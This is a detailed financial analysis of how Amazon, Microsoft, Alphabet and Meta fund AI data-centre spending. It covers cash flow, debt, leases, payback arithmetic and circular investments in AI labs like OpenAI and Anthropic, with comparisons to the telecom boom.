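AWS added $96.5 billion of property in 2025. By this measure, its own operating income and depreciation covered about 70% of that, and the surplus from shops, advertising and Prime could have covered another 12%. So AWS paid for most of its own expansion, and the businesses that people cite as Amazon's safety cushion could have added fairly little.

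These estimates differ from true segment cash flows because they do not account for tax, share-based pay or the timing of payments, and the additions include equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for. Amazon's actual free cash flow in 2025 was $11.2 billion, which matches the retail figure in the table only by coincidence.

Amazon's figures also give a rough return on capital for AWS. Its operating income was 30% of average assets in 2024 and 22% in 2025. A pre-tax return of 22% is still high, and part of the decline came from sites that had not opened or had only just opened. AWS earned $48.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, which means much of that investment has since begun to produce income.

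The best available check for Microsoft is cruder. Its two segments outside Intelligent Cloud earned $98.3 billion in fiscal 2026, or about $80 billion after tax at the company's average rate. The after-tax figure equals 69% of capital expenditure, down from 107% a year earlier. The share that the segments' cash could cover is somewhat higher, because depreciation lowered their profits without using cash, but nobody outside Microsoft can say by how much. The segments' results also include revenue from Copilot, an AI product.

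### Cash flow in the latest year and quarter

The next table compares four hyperscalers. Annual figures cover the year to June 2026 for Microsoft and 2025 for the others. Quarterly figures cover July to September 2026.

| Company | Operating cash flow, year | Capital expenditure, year | Free cash flow, year | Capital expenditure, quarter | Free cash flow, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $182.9 billion | $115.9 billion | $67.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |
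| Amazon | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion | $77.3 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $164.7 billion | $91.4 billion | $73.3 billion | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | $43.6 billion | $34.9 billion | Negative |

All four companies had money left over in their latest full year, but only Microsoft did in the latest quarter. Oracle was already short in the year to May 2025, when it spent $21.2 billion and its operations brought in $20.8 billion.

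Amazon's quarterly figure comes from 张, who adds that analysts had expected an outflow of only $7.7 billion. The figure is consistent with the twelve-month totals in Amazon's press releases, which went from minus $7.6 billion in June, according to Amazon (2026), to minus $42.4 billion in September. The quarter was therefore $34.8 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025, when Amazon roughly broke even. Not all of the spending is for AI, because Amazon's plan for the year also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio.

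According to a Reuters count cited by Huxiu, the operations of all five hyperscalers brought in $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The companies spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure, leaving a combined shortfall of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier.

Operating cash flow would still have covered about 97% of the spending, so in that sense it is true that these companies mostly finance AI internally. But operating cash flow includes everything the cloud segments earn, so this doesn't show that the money came from businesses other than AI. The total also hides differences between companies, since Microsoft's surplus doesn't fund Amazon's spending.

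Even free cash flow does not capture everything a company has bought. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew from $6.9 billion to $26.7 billion during fiscal 2026. If Microsoft had paid enough to keep them level, its free cash flow would have been lower, at about $47 billion. Microsoft also spent cash to help secure components and recorded that spending outside capital expenditure. It took on $24.6 billion of assets through finance leases, which resemble buying on credit.

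Lower tax payments helped Microsoft's operating cash flow. The company paid $21.2 billion in income tax in fiscal 2026, down from $28.7 billion, although its profit before tax had risen by about a third. One reason is that companies can often deduct equipment from taxable income sooner than they depreciate it in their accounts. The build-out therefore increases operating cash flow at first, but the company pays more tax later unless it keeps increasing its equipment purchases.

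### New debt and future leases

Amazon and Alphabet have filled the gap by raising money from investors. Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion in the third quarter, and its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of bonds. It spent $39.8 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2025, but in the same months of 2026 it bought back none and began selling new shares.

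Meta's long-term debt grew from $58.7 billion to $80.9 billion in a year, and the rating agency S&P lowered Meta's credit outlook to negative. Microsoft issued no new bonds in fiscal 2026 and repaid $3 billion, but it had only about $18 billion of free cash flow left after dividends and share buybacks.

Microsoft's larger obligations are elsewhere. At the end of June 2026 it had contracted to pay $743.8 billion in future years.

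| Obligation | Due by June 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | $32.4 billion | $411.1 billion | $443.5 billion |
| Purchases, mainly for data centres | $169.0 billion | $25.1 billion | $194.1 billion |
| Debt and interest | $10.7 billion | $61.0 billion | $71.7 billion |
| Construction | $29.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $34.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$241.9 billion** | **$501.9 billion** | **$743.8 billion** |

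Leases that had not yet begun made up $329.1 billion of this and were not yet on the balance sheet. They run for up to 20 years, and some depend on conditions that may not be met. Amazon listed $96.4 billion of such leases as of the end of 2025 in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its accounts.

The amount due by June 2027 exceeds Microsoft's fiscal 2026 operating cash flow of $182.9 billion. Microsoft will not necessarily run short, because its operating cash flow grew by a third that year, it held $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and some of the payments, such as rent, are running costs that it deducts when calculating operating cash flow. But the contracts limit how quickly it could cut spending if demand for AI fell.

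### The Bank of England's warning

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that trouble in one place will spread.

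The hyperscalers other than Oracle have fairly small debts compared with what they earn. In the third quarter, operating income was about 16 times interest expense at Amazon and about 42 times at Alphabet. Amazon's long-term debt was roughly equal to one year of operating cash flow. Microsoft still had a AAA credit rating, the highest possible.

Comparing Big Tech's bonds with its earnings is less reassuring about the future, because the debt is growing so quickly. Huxiu reports that JPMorgan forecasts Amazon's free cash flow could reach minus $128 billion in 2027. If Amazon borrowed all of that, its long-term debt would rise to about $300 billion. The comparison also leaves out leases, which at Microsoft are more than six times as large as debt and interest combined.

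The Bank's concerns went beyond the largest borrowers. A developer that borrows to build a data centre may depend on a single tenant, and its lenders may know little about that tenant's finances. Amazon's ability to pay its own interest does not protect those lenders.

### Revenue needed to pay back the investment

So far the question has been whether the companies can find the money. Wang and Chen's payback condition tests whether they will earn it back:

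AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ *L* + operating costs + *r* × *K*

Here *L* is the useful life of the equipment in years, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the cost of capital. The first term on the right is depreciation, and the last is the charge for capital. The formula includes depreciation on only one year's spending, so it is safest to apply it to one year's purchases and the revenue they bring in.

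The $10 billion data centre described earlier fails the test. With a 10% cost of capital, it needs $3.4 billion of revenue in its first year to cover depreciation ($1.6 billion), running costs ($0.8 billion) and the charge for capital ($1.0 billion), but it takes in $2.8 billion. The charge for capital falls as the company recovers its money, but it averages about $0.7 billion a year over the first five years. That is more than the annual profit of $0.4 billion, so the site would be a poor investment even though it would add to segment profit every year.

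The next table applies the condition to each $100 billion of AI spending, assuming running costs of $8 billion a year.

| Case | Useful life | Cost of capital | Depreciation | Charge for capital | Annual revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6 years | 8% | $16.7 billion | $8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| Middle | 5 years | 10% | $20.0 billion | $10 billion | $38.0 billion |
| Harsh | 3 years | 12% | $33.3 billion | $12 billion | $53.3 billion |

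Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent about $310 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. If all of it had been for cloud and AI, they would need about $118 billion of extra annual revenue in the middle case and $165 billion in the harsh one. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS, Google Cloud and Azure together brought in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That is above the middle case and slightly below the harsh one, which gives defenders of the spending reasonable support. The growth came from the cloud businesses rather than from search or shopping.

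The three companies planned to spend at least $570 billion in 2026, which would require a much larger increase in annual revenue, about $217 billion in the middle case. They would add about $260 billion if each cloud business kept growing at its latest rate for another year, but Google Cloud would have to double again. The revenue must also last as long as the equipment does, and part of it comes from AI labs, which may not be able to keep paying.

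Several of these inputs are guesses because the companies' filings do not give them. The filings lack comparable figures for AI revenue, the share of capital expenditure that is for AI, and the cost of running AI servers. They give a range of assumed lives but not how long AI chips actually earn money. They also omit how fully customers use the servers, which can matter as much as any other input. At the example data centre, a 10% drop in paid use would reduce annual reported profit by $280 million, or 70%, if running costs stayed the same.

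## How money passes between hyperscalers and AI labs, and where it appears in the accounts

Hyperscalers need cloud revenue to repay their investment, and part of that revenue comes from AI labs they help fund. In the simplest form of circular financing, a hyperscaler buys shares in a lab and the lab spends the money on that hyperscaler's cloud. The cash leaves the hyperscaler as an investment and comes back as revenue. Even if every entry complies with the accounting rules, the segment note would not show the connection.

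### A $10 billion round trip

Suppose a hyperscaler pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on the hyperscaler's cloud. Serving the lab costs $3 billion in power and staff, plus $3 billion of depreciation on servers the hyperscaler already owns. Later, another investor buys shares in the lab at a price that values the hyperscaler's stake at $25 billion. The table leaves out tax.

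| Event | Cash | Other assets | Cloud segment | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler buys the shares | –$10 billion | Investment +$10 billion | No effect | No effect |
| Lab buys computing power | +$7 billion | Servers –$3 billion | Revenue +$10 billion, profit +$4 billion | No effect |
| New investor pays a higher price | No effect | Investment +$15 billion | No effect | +$15 billion |
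| **Total** | **–$3 billion** | **+$22 billion** | **Profit +$4 billion** | **+$15 billion** |

The hyperscaler reports $19 billion of profit before tax and has $3 billion less cash than it started with. The $4 billion of cloud profit adds to segment growth. The $15 billion gain goes into other income, which is listed after operating income and isn't part of any segment.

Free cash flow also makes the company's cash position look better than it is, because buying shares in a lab does not count as capital expenditure. The measure therefore includes the $7 billion that came back but excludes the $10 billion that went out. Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Deducting those investments would have lowered its free cash flow for the year to June from minus $7.6 billion to minus $32.6 billion.

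Now suppose the lab fails. The hyperscaler writes off its $25 billion stake through other income. Overall, it has lost $6 billion, the amount it spent on power, staff and servers. But the cloud segment still shows a $4 billion profit, because the hyperscaler never charges the loss on the shares to that segment.

Under US revenue rules, a supplier that pays more than fair value for a customer's shares must generally deduct the excess from its revenue. If the stake in the example had been worth only $8 billion at the time of purchase, the hyperscaler would report $8 billion of revenue instead of $10 billion. But the fair value of a private lab is hard to establish, and the rule doesn't reduce reported revenue when the hyperscaler pays a fair price.

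### Why the sale does not cancel out

A company that controls another must consolidate it, which means adding the other's accounts to its own and removing sales between the two. If the hyperscaler controlled the lab, its $10 billion of cloud revenue would cancel against the lab's $10 billion computing bill. The hyperscaler would also record no gain on the shares. The combined accounts would show a $6 billion loss straight away, instead of a $19 billion profit followed by a $25 billion write-off.

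Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* for December 2025 explains when an investor must consolidate a company in which voting rights may not settle who has control. The investor must have both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the company's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits. A large stake alone is not enough, because a hyperscaler could easily have the financial exposure without the power. Microsoft concluded that it did not meet the test for any of its investments of this kind, and it does not consolidate OpenAI.

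Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but it does not remove a quarter of its sales to OpenAI from its revenue. Under the equity method, an investor generally defers its share of the profit on goods it sells to the other company until that company uses or resells them. A lab uses computing power as the cloud company supplies it, so there is usually no profit to defer.

### Microsoft's accounts for OpenAI

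ASC 850, the accounting standard on related parties, requires a company to disclose its material dealings with them, including the amounts involved and any money owed. Any company in which it holds an equity-method stake counts as a related party. Microsoft disclosed under this rule that it earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, including its share of OpenAI's own revenue. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI.

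The disclosure is useful, but Microsoft does not divide the $24.1 billion between its segments or give the profit it earned on it. The corresponding paragraph in the December 2025 quarterly report described Microsoft's stake and its funding but gave no revenue figure.

Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using a variant of the equity method called hypothetical liquidation at book value, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share. It calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's books, and records the change in that amount over the period as a gain or loss.

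With this method, an investor can record a gain when its share of a lab shrinks. Suppose a lab has net assets of $20 billion, of which an investor would receive 40%, or $8 billion. Outsiders then put in $30 billion of cash, which raises net assets to $50 billion and reduces the investor's share to 32%, or $16 billion. The investor records a "dilution gain" of $8 billion, although it has sold nothing and received no cash.

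If the lab then spends $10 billion on the investor's cloud and earns nothing, its net assets fall by $10 billion and the investor's claim falls by $3.2 billion. The investor records $10 billion of revenue in its cloud segment and a $3.2 billion loss in other income, which is not included in segment results.

Microsoft recorded net losses from OpenAI of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Most of that was a dilution gain from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. In the quarter to December 2025, which included the dilution gain, Microsoft's operating income rose 21% while its net profit rose 60%.

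### Amazon's and Alphabet's gains

Amazon holds its stake in Anthropic as nonvoting preferred shares and as convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. It revalues the shares when a new transaction shows a different price and records the change in other income. It revalues the notes every quarter, but it records any gains directly in shareholders' equity and moves them into profit only when it converts the notes.

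Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's figures for the first quarter of 2026. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion on its preferred shares and another $4.5 billion from converting notes, together the $16.8 billion that Amazon (2026) announced. At the end of March it valued the shares at $32.0 billion and the remaining notes at $42.2 billion, having paid about $8 billion for the whole investment. It had not yet included about $36.3 billion of the gain on the notes in its profit.

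| Quarter | AWS operating income | Gains, mainly on Anthropic | Amazon's net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion | $21.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $14.2 billion | $16.8 billion | $30.3 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $16.6 billion | $53.4 billion | $62.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.8 billion | None announced | $20.7 billion |

AWS earned more in each successive quarter listed, while Amazon's net profit doubled and then fell by two thirds. In the latest quarter, operating income was 61% higher than a year earlier but net profit was slightly lower. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion Anthropic gain in the earlier period. S&P Global (2026) considered operating income a cleaner measure of Amazon's performance for the same reason.

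Alphabet also revalues its private holdings when a new price appears. Molla, in *Google’s business did great*, put its investment gains for the first quarter of 2026 at $36.9 billion, largely from stakes in private companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported that the gains from revaluing private companies came to about $28.7 billion after tax, nearly half of Alphabet's record profit.

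The second-quarter gain was much larger, at $99 billion. It accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share, Fortune (2026) reported. Without it, earnings would have been $2.85 a share, close to the $2.88 that analysts had expected. The gain cannot all be credited to AI labs. The same report named Anthropic and SpaceX as the main sources and noted that the split was unclear, while another Fortune (2026) report attributed most of the gains to SpaceX, which had gone public in June.

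These gains weaken the common argument that Big Tech has solid earnings to fall back on, at least when that argument relies on net profit. Part of net profit comes from higher estimates of what AI labs are worth, and that part would reverse if the labs lost value. Segment profit excludes these gains.

A hyperscaler may also invest in the funding round whose price it then uses to revalue its older shares. Amazon supplied $5 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in one round, so it could hardly have set the price alone. In a smaller round, an existing shareholder's money could affect the price much more.

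Amazon discloses in the notes to its accounts that it supplies Anthropic with cloud services, including Amazon's own chips, but the passage Calcbench quotes gives no amount. Amazon does not use the equity method for Anthropic, so the rule that makes OpenAI a related party of Microsoft does not apply. Investors therefore know what Microsoft earns from OpenAI but not what Amazon earns from Anthropic, even though Amazon has invested more.

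### The main deals

The figures for Amazon and Anthropic below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on both companies' filings.

| Investor | Lab | Money paid or promised | What the lab buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $11.9 billion paid out of $13.0 billion | Computing power from Azure |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $18 billion paid by June 2026, up to $15 billion more available | At least $110 billion of AWS services by April 2036 |
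| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion paid in early 2026, $35 billion more on conditions | Computing power from AWS |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | An estimated 14% stake, then a further $40 billion commitment in April 2026 | Computing power from Google Cloud |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure services, running on Nvidia chips |
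| Nvidia | OpenAI | Part of a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 | Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies |

The announced investments add up to more than the cash that has changed hands. Amazon accounted for $50 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion round but initially paid only $15 billion. It can buy the other $35 billion of shares at any time, but is required to only if OpenAI goes public or meets certain milestones. Calcbench cites a Financial Times report that the milestone is artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition.

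Google may buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public, but any purchase would reduce the amount Anthropic can draw under a related funding agreement. Adding the two amounts in full would count some of the money twice.

### Direct and system-wide circularity

Circularity is direct when a company's own investment comes back to it as revenue. Microsoft discloses enough to test for this. It had paid $11.7 billion of its commitment to OpenAI by December 2025 and $11.9 billion by June 2026, so it supplied about $0.2 billion of new cash in the second half of the fiscal year. If Microsoft's $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI was spread evenly over the year, its new investment could have paid for less than 2% of that revenue in those six months.

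All the cash Microsoft had ever invested in OpenAI would cover only 49% of that year's revenue from OpenAI, and OpenAI had already spent much of that cash. Microsoft's investment therefore cannot explain most of its sales to OpenAI. This comparison leaves out credit, however, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in June.

Other investors' money might explain much more of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. The $15 billion that Amazon invested in OpenAI in early 2026 equals 62% of that year's revenue. OpenAI could have used the money to pay its Azure bill, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it went to Microsoft.

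Circularity is system-wide when AI suppliers as a group fund the labs that buy from them, even if no supplier gets its own money back. Suppose hyperscaler A invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it at hyperscaler B, while B invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it at A. Testing each hyperscaler for direct circularity would reveal none, but together they have invested $20 billion and received $20 billion in revenue, none of it from customers outside these four companies.

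The real deals partly fit this pattern. Amazon has invested in OpenAI, which buys from Microsoft, and Microsoft has agreed to invest in Anthropic, which buys from Amazon. Both labs also have paying customers and other shareholders, so only part of what they spend can come from their suppliers.

Money from a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund is not circular, because it comes from outside the industry, but it can stop as suddenly as money from a hyperscaler. If a hyperscaler's largest customer pays its bills from new funding, the hyperscaler has a financing risk whether or not any of that funding came from another hyperscaler.

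An analyst could measure system-wide circularity by treating the hyperscalers, chip makers and labs as a single company and removing every sale between them. The remaining revenue would come from people and businesses that use AI. No company has to prepare such accounts, and the published segments do not contain the figures needed to build them.

### Why segment figures cannot trace the money

Cash is interchangeable, so even complete records might not show which money funded a payment. Suppose a lab receives $10 billion from a hyperscaler, $15 billion from other investors and $20 billion from customers. It spends $12 billion on that hyperscaler's cloud and $28 billion on other things. The $12 billion could include all of the hyperscaler's $10 billion, some of it or none.

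- If the lab spends the hyperscaler's investment on its cloud first, the answer is $10 billion, or 83%.
- If it pays the cloud bill from customers' money, the answer is zero.
- If every payment draws on all three sources in proportion, the answer is $2.7 billion, or 22%.

All three answers fit the same bank statements. It is more useful to ask what the lab would have bought without the investment. The lab might have raised the money elsewhere and bought just as much, or it might have spent $10 billion less on computing. Accounts cannot show which, because they record only what happened.

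The segment note doesn't contain the data needed for the three calculations above. It reports revenue from outside customers but doesn't show where those customers got their money. Intelligent Cloud revenue therefore combines payments from a bank that buys cloud storage out of its profits with payments from a lab that uses money from last month's funding round.

Loops that run through other companies are harder still to detect. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which uses the money for its first payments to Oracle. The OpenAI contract helps Oracle borrow, and Oracle buys $20 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's accounts show a sale to Oracle, and Oracle's show revenue from a customer in which it has no stake. Nvidia's revenue is also twice its investment, because Oracle added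 borrowed money.

Timing can also hide the connection between an investment and the revenue it funds. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic's spending commitment to AWS runs until 2036. A lab may spend money from a funding round on computing several years later, so the investment and the revenue appear in different annual reports. With chips, the order can be reversed, because Oracle has to buy them before OpenAI can start paying to use them.

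### Customer loans in the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel, the leading North American makers of telecom equipment, lent on a large scale to new telephone and internet companies that could not otherwise afford to buy from them. The supplier recorded revenue on delivery and showed the loan as an asset. If the customer later failed, the supplier wrote off the loan, but the sale had already counted toward its reported growth.

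By late 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a quarter of its annual revenue. Nortel had promised more than $3 billion. Winstar, a start-up that offered wireless internet connections to office buildings, borrowed from Lucent under a credit line of up to $2 billion and went bankrupt in April 2001.

Lucent's revenue fell from $28.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002. Nortel's fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to $17.5 billion in 2001. Bad loans to customers caused only part of the decline, since healthy customers also cut their orders once it became clear that the industry had built too much. But the loans had enlarged the boom, and when a borrower failed, the supplier lost both a customer and an asset.

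Hyperscalers face that same double loss. In the $10 billion example, the lab's failure would end its cloud purchases and wipe out the hyperscaler's $25 billion investment. But a lab does not have to repay shareholders on a fixed date, so selling shares is less likely than borrowing to push it into bankruptcy.

Microsoft's $11.9 billion is small compared with Lucent's promises, at 3.6% of Microsoft's annual revenue. Amazon has paid or may have to pay the two labs $83 billion, including conditional sums. That is about a tenth of Amazon's total revenue at its latest quarterly pace, so the risk looks modest for the company as a whole. It looks considerable for AWS, the business the labs buy from, because the same sum is 45% of AWS revenue at that pace.

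### Capacity swaps

Some telecom carriers went further and sold network capacity to each other. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. Their payments cancel out, so neither gains any cash. Each records $100 million of revenue immediately but treats its purchase as an asset and spreads the expense over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Leaving aside the cost of the capacity it sold, each appears to have made a $95 million profit in the first year.

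Global Crossing and Qwest were among the carriers that did this. Global Crossing's bankruptcy led to SEC allegations over reciprocal deals. In 2004, the SEC alleged that Qwest had fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, much of it from one-off sales of capacity and equipment. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

Deals between hyperscalers and labs differ from the worst of these swaps because labs use the computing power to train models and serve customers, whereas carriers often bought capacity they did not need. There is no comparable evidence that hyperscalers have invented sales.

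In one respect, though, today's accounting is more favorable to operating profit. A carrier in a swap eventually had to deduct the whole cost of its purchase from operating profit, at $5 million a year. A hyperscaler never does this with the cost of its shares in a lab, and if the shares become worthless, it records the loss in other income.

### The case against circular financing

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that circular financing and similar private deals make up a sizeable share of the AI industry's funding and expected revenue. It described the terms of these deals as "typically poorly disclosed" and saw a risk that companies would pledge the same asset as security more than once.

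BIS also pointed to data centres that outside developers build and lease to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler leaves early, the developer loses its tenant and still owes the debt. The construction and engineering firms involved have comparatively weak finances, and a sudden cut in spending would hurt them quickly.

Its economists modelled the build-out as a contest in which companies keep spending because they expect only a few winners. As the companies commit more, the industry gains less after costs. In the pessimistic scenario, where AI proves half as productive as hoped and some of the funding between companies unwinds, the industry could end up with a net loss. The model shows how rivalry and funding between companies can make overbuilding worse, but its results depend on its assumptions and do not indicate how likely the scenario is.

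The BIS estimate of circular financing deserves some caution because it uses multi-year commitments announced by April 2026. The cash paid can be much less than the headline amount, as Amazon's deal with OpenAI shows. In January, another BIS publication, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

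Critics worry that these deals reinforce each other. A hyperscaler's investment helps a lab buy more computing power, which speeds up the hyperscaler's cloud growth. Faster growth and gains on the stake may lift the hyperscaler's share price and make it easier to raise money for more data centres and investments. These effects would reverse if investors lost confidence in the labs.

### The case for it

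Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. Carmakers lend to car buyers through their own finance companies, and the cars are still useful and the sales still real. A lab needs huge amounts of computing power years before its models earn enough to pay for it, and a hyperscaler has cash, knows the technology and gains if the lab succeeds. Amazon also gets a demanding customer for the chips it designs, which may help it sell them to others.

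They can also point to demand from customers who receive no money from hyperscalers. Amazon reported in October 2026 that large American companies were spending nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for using AI models. It did not publish the amount, so the growth may have started from a small base. Anthropic's revenue is more informative. EconoTimes reports that it reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with the $10 billion that Amazon invested in the same period.

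Payments from a lab's own customers are the best evidence in this dispute. A lab that can cover its computing bill from sales can keep buying without its suppliers' money and use any investment from them to grow, but one that can't will have to cut its purchases when that funding stops, however useful its models are. Microsoft's figures rule out the crudest version of the criticism, that a hyperscaler simply buys its own revenue, but they don't show whether OpenAI can cover its computing bill from sales.

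## How much cloud revenue and backlog comes from the AI labs

Microsoft disclosed under the related-party rule that it earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, which is the only audited figure for what a hyperscaler earns from an AI lab. The total includes revenue-sharing payments from OpenAI's own sales, so OpenAI's spending on computing power was lower, probably by a few billion dollars.

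The $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed at the end of June is not, by itself, good evidence that OpenAI pays late. It equals about three months of that revenue, and Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. But OpenAI's purchases were growing quickly, so its latest bills were larger than the average. Measured against the $10 billion that OpenAI brought in over the following quarter, the debt is about 55 days of revenue.

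### Microsoft's growth without OpenAI

Intelligent Cloud's revenue grew 29.7% in fiscal 2026, from $106.3 billion to $137.8 billion. Since Microsoft gives no split by segment, the calculation here assumes that all of OpenAI's money went to Intelligent Cloud. If OpenAI brought in $10 billion the year before, the rest of the segment grew 18%:

- fiscal 2025 without OpenAI: $106.3 billion − $10.0 billion = $96.3 billion
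- fiscal 2026 without OpenAI: $137.8 billion − $24.1 billion = $113.7 billion
- growth: 113.7 ÷ 96.3 = 1.18, or 18%

The $10 billion is a guess, because Microsoft published no figure for fiscal 2025. MZ (2026), a former Azure salesperson who still owns Microsoft shares, estimated $10 billion to $15 billion in the newsletter Overweight Skepticism. MZ worked backwards from press reports that put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $17.2 billion in calendar 2025.

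A cruder method gives an answer inside that range. Fiscal 2026 began six months after calendar 2025 did, and revenue from OpenAI was 1.4 times as high in fiscal 2026 (24.1 ÷ 17.2). If it had grown at the same pace over the previous six months, fiscal 2025 revenue would be 17.2 ÷ 1.4, or about $12.3 billion.

| OpenAI revenue in fiscal 2025 | Intelligent Cloud growth without OpenAI | OpenAI's share of Intelligent Cloud growth | OpenAI's share of Microsoft Cloud growth |
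|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| $12.3 billion | 21% | 37% | 26% |
| $10 billion | 18% | 45% | 31% |
| Zero (wrong) | 7% | 76% | 53% |

The growth estimate depends less on the assumption about segments than on the missing prior-year figure. If Microsoft recorded $4 billion of the 2026 revenue and $2 billion of the 2025 revenue outside Intelligent Cloud, the rest of the segment would have grown about 20% instead of 18% in the $10 billion case.

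OpenAI probably accounted for between a quarter and a half of Intelligent Cloud's growth. Without OpenAI, the segment would still have grown faster than most large companies, but noticeably more slowly than reported.

### Where the 69% claim comes from

Commentators often repeat a much higher figure, that OpenAI supplied 69% of Intelligent Cloud's growth and that the segment grew only 8% without it. MZ reproduced both numbers. Intelligent Cloud's revenue grew by $24.8 billion in calendar 2025, from $95.6 billion to $120.4 billion, and $17.2 billion is 69% of that increase.

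OpenAI's contribution to the segment's growth is the increase in its spending with Microsoft from 2024 to 2025. MZ estimates that OpenAI spent $6 billion to $13 billion with Microsoft in 2024. Subtracting that from its 2025 bill of $17.2 billion leaves an increase of $4 billion to $11 billion, or 17% to 45% of the segment's growth. The rest of the segment then grew 15% to 25%. Comparing OpenAI's whole 2025 bill with the segment's increase would be correct only if OpenAI had bought nothing from Microsoft in 2024. The last row of the table above contains the same error.

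MZ estimates that OpenAI supplied 20% to 46% of Microsoft's cloud growth in fiscal 2026. About half of that spread comes from the missing prior-year figure, and the other half from the choice of what to count as the cloud. MZ's conclusion uses Microsoft Cloud, a broad measure that also includes office subscriptions, and puts OpenAI's share at 20% to 31%. The Intelligent Cloud figures of 29% to 45% are more relevant to how far Microsoft's data-centre business depends on OpenAI.

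The figure in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, is OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue, not of its cloud growth. It is plausible. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft put its annual AI revenue run rate at more than $37 billion, up 123% in a year, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of $37 billion. OpenAI's share for the year could be higher, since AI revenue was below that pace for most of the year, or lower if Microsoft leaves the revenue-sharing payments out of its AI figure.

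OpenAI can account for most of Microsoft's AI revenue and, at the same time, a minority of its cloud growth, because much of Azure's business is not AI. OpenAI's share of AI revenue matters more for judging whether there is an investment bubble. If roughly two thirds of that revenue comes from one lab, the return on the data centres depends heavily on that lab continuing to buy.

### The September 2026 quarter

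Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI has since grown. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices together. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) notes that it is still unclear what makes up this revenue. If OpenAI stays above 10% of Microsoft's revenue for the whole of fiscal 2027, Microsoft will also have to disclose that revenue under the rule on large customers.

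OpenAI's $17.2 billion bill for calendar 2025 averages $4.3 billion a quarter. Using that as a stand-in for the September 2025 quarter gives a rough estimate of growth without OpenAI:

| Period | Microsoft's revenue growth | Growth without OpenAI | OpenAI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 18% | 14% | 24% |
| September 2026 quarter | 19% | 12% | 39% |

These figures cover the whole company, including Windows and office software, so they don't depend on which segment received the money. Microsoft's overall growth sped up slightly, while growth from customers other than OpenAI probably slowed.

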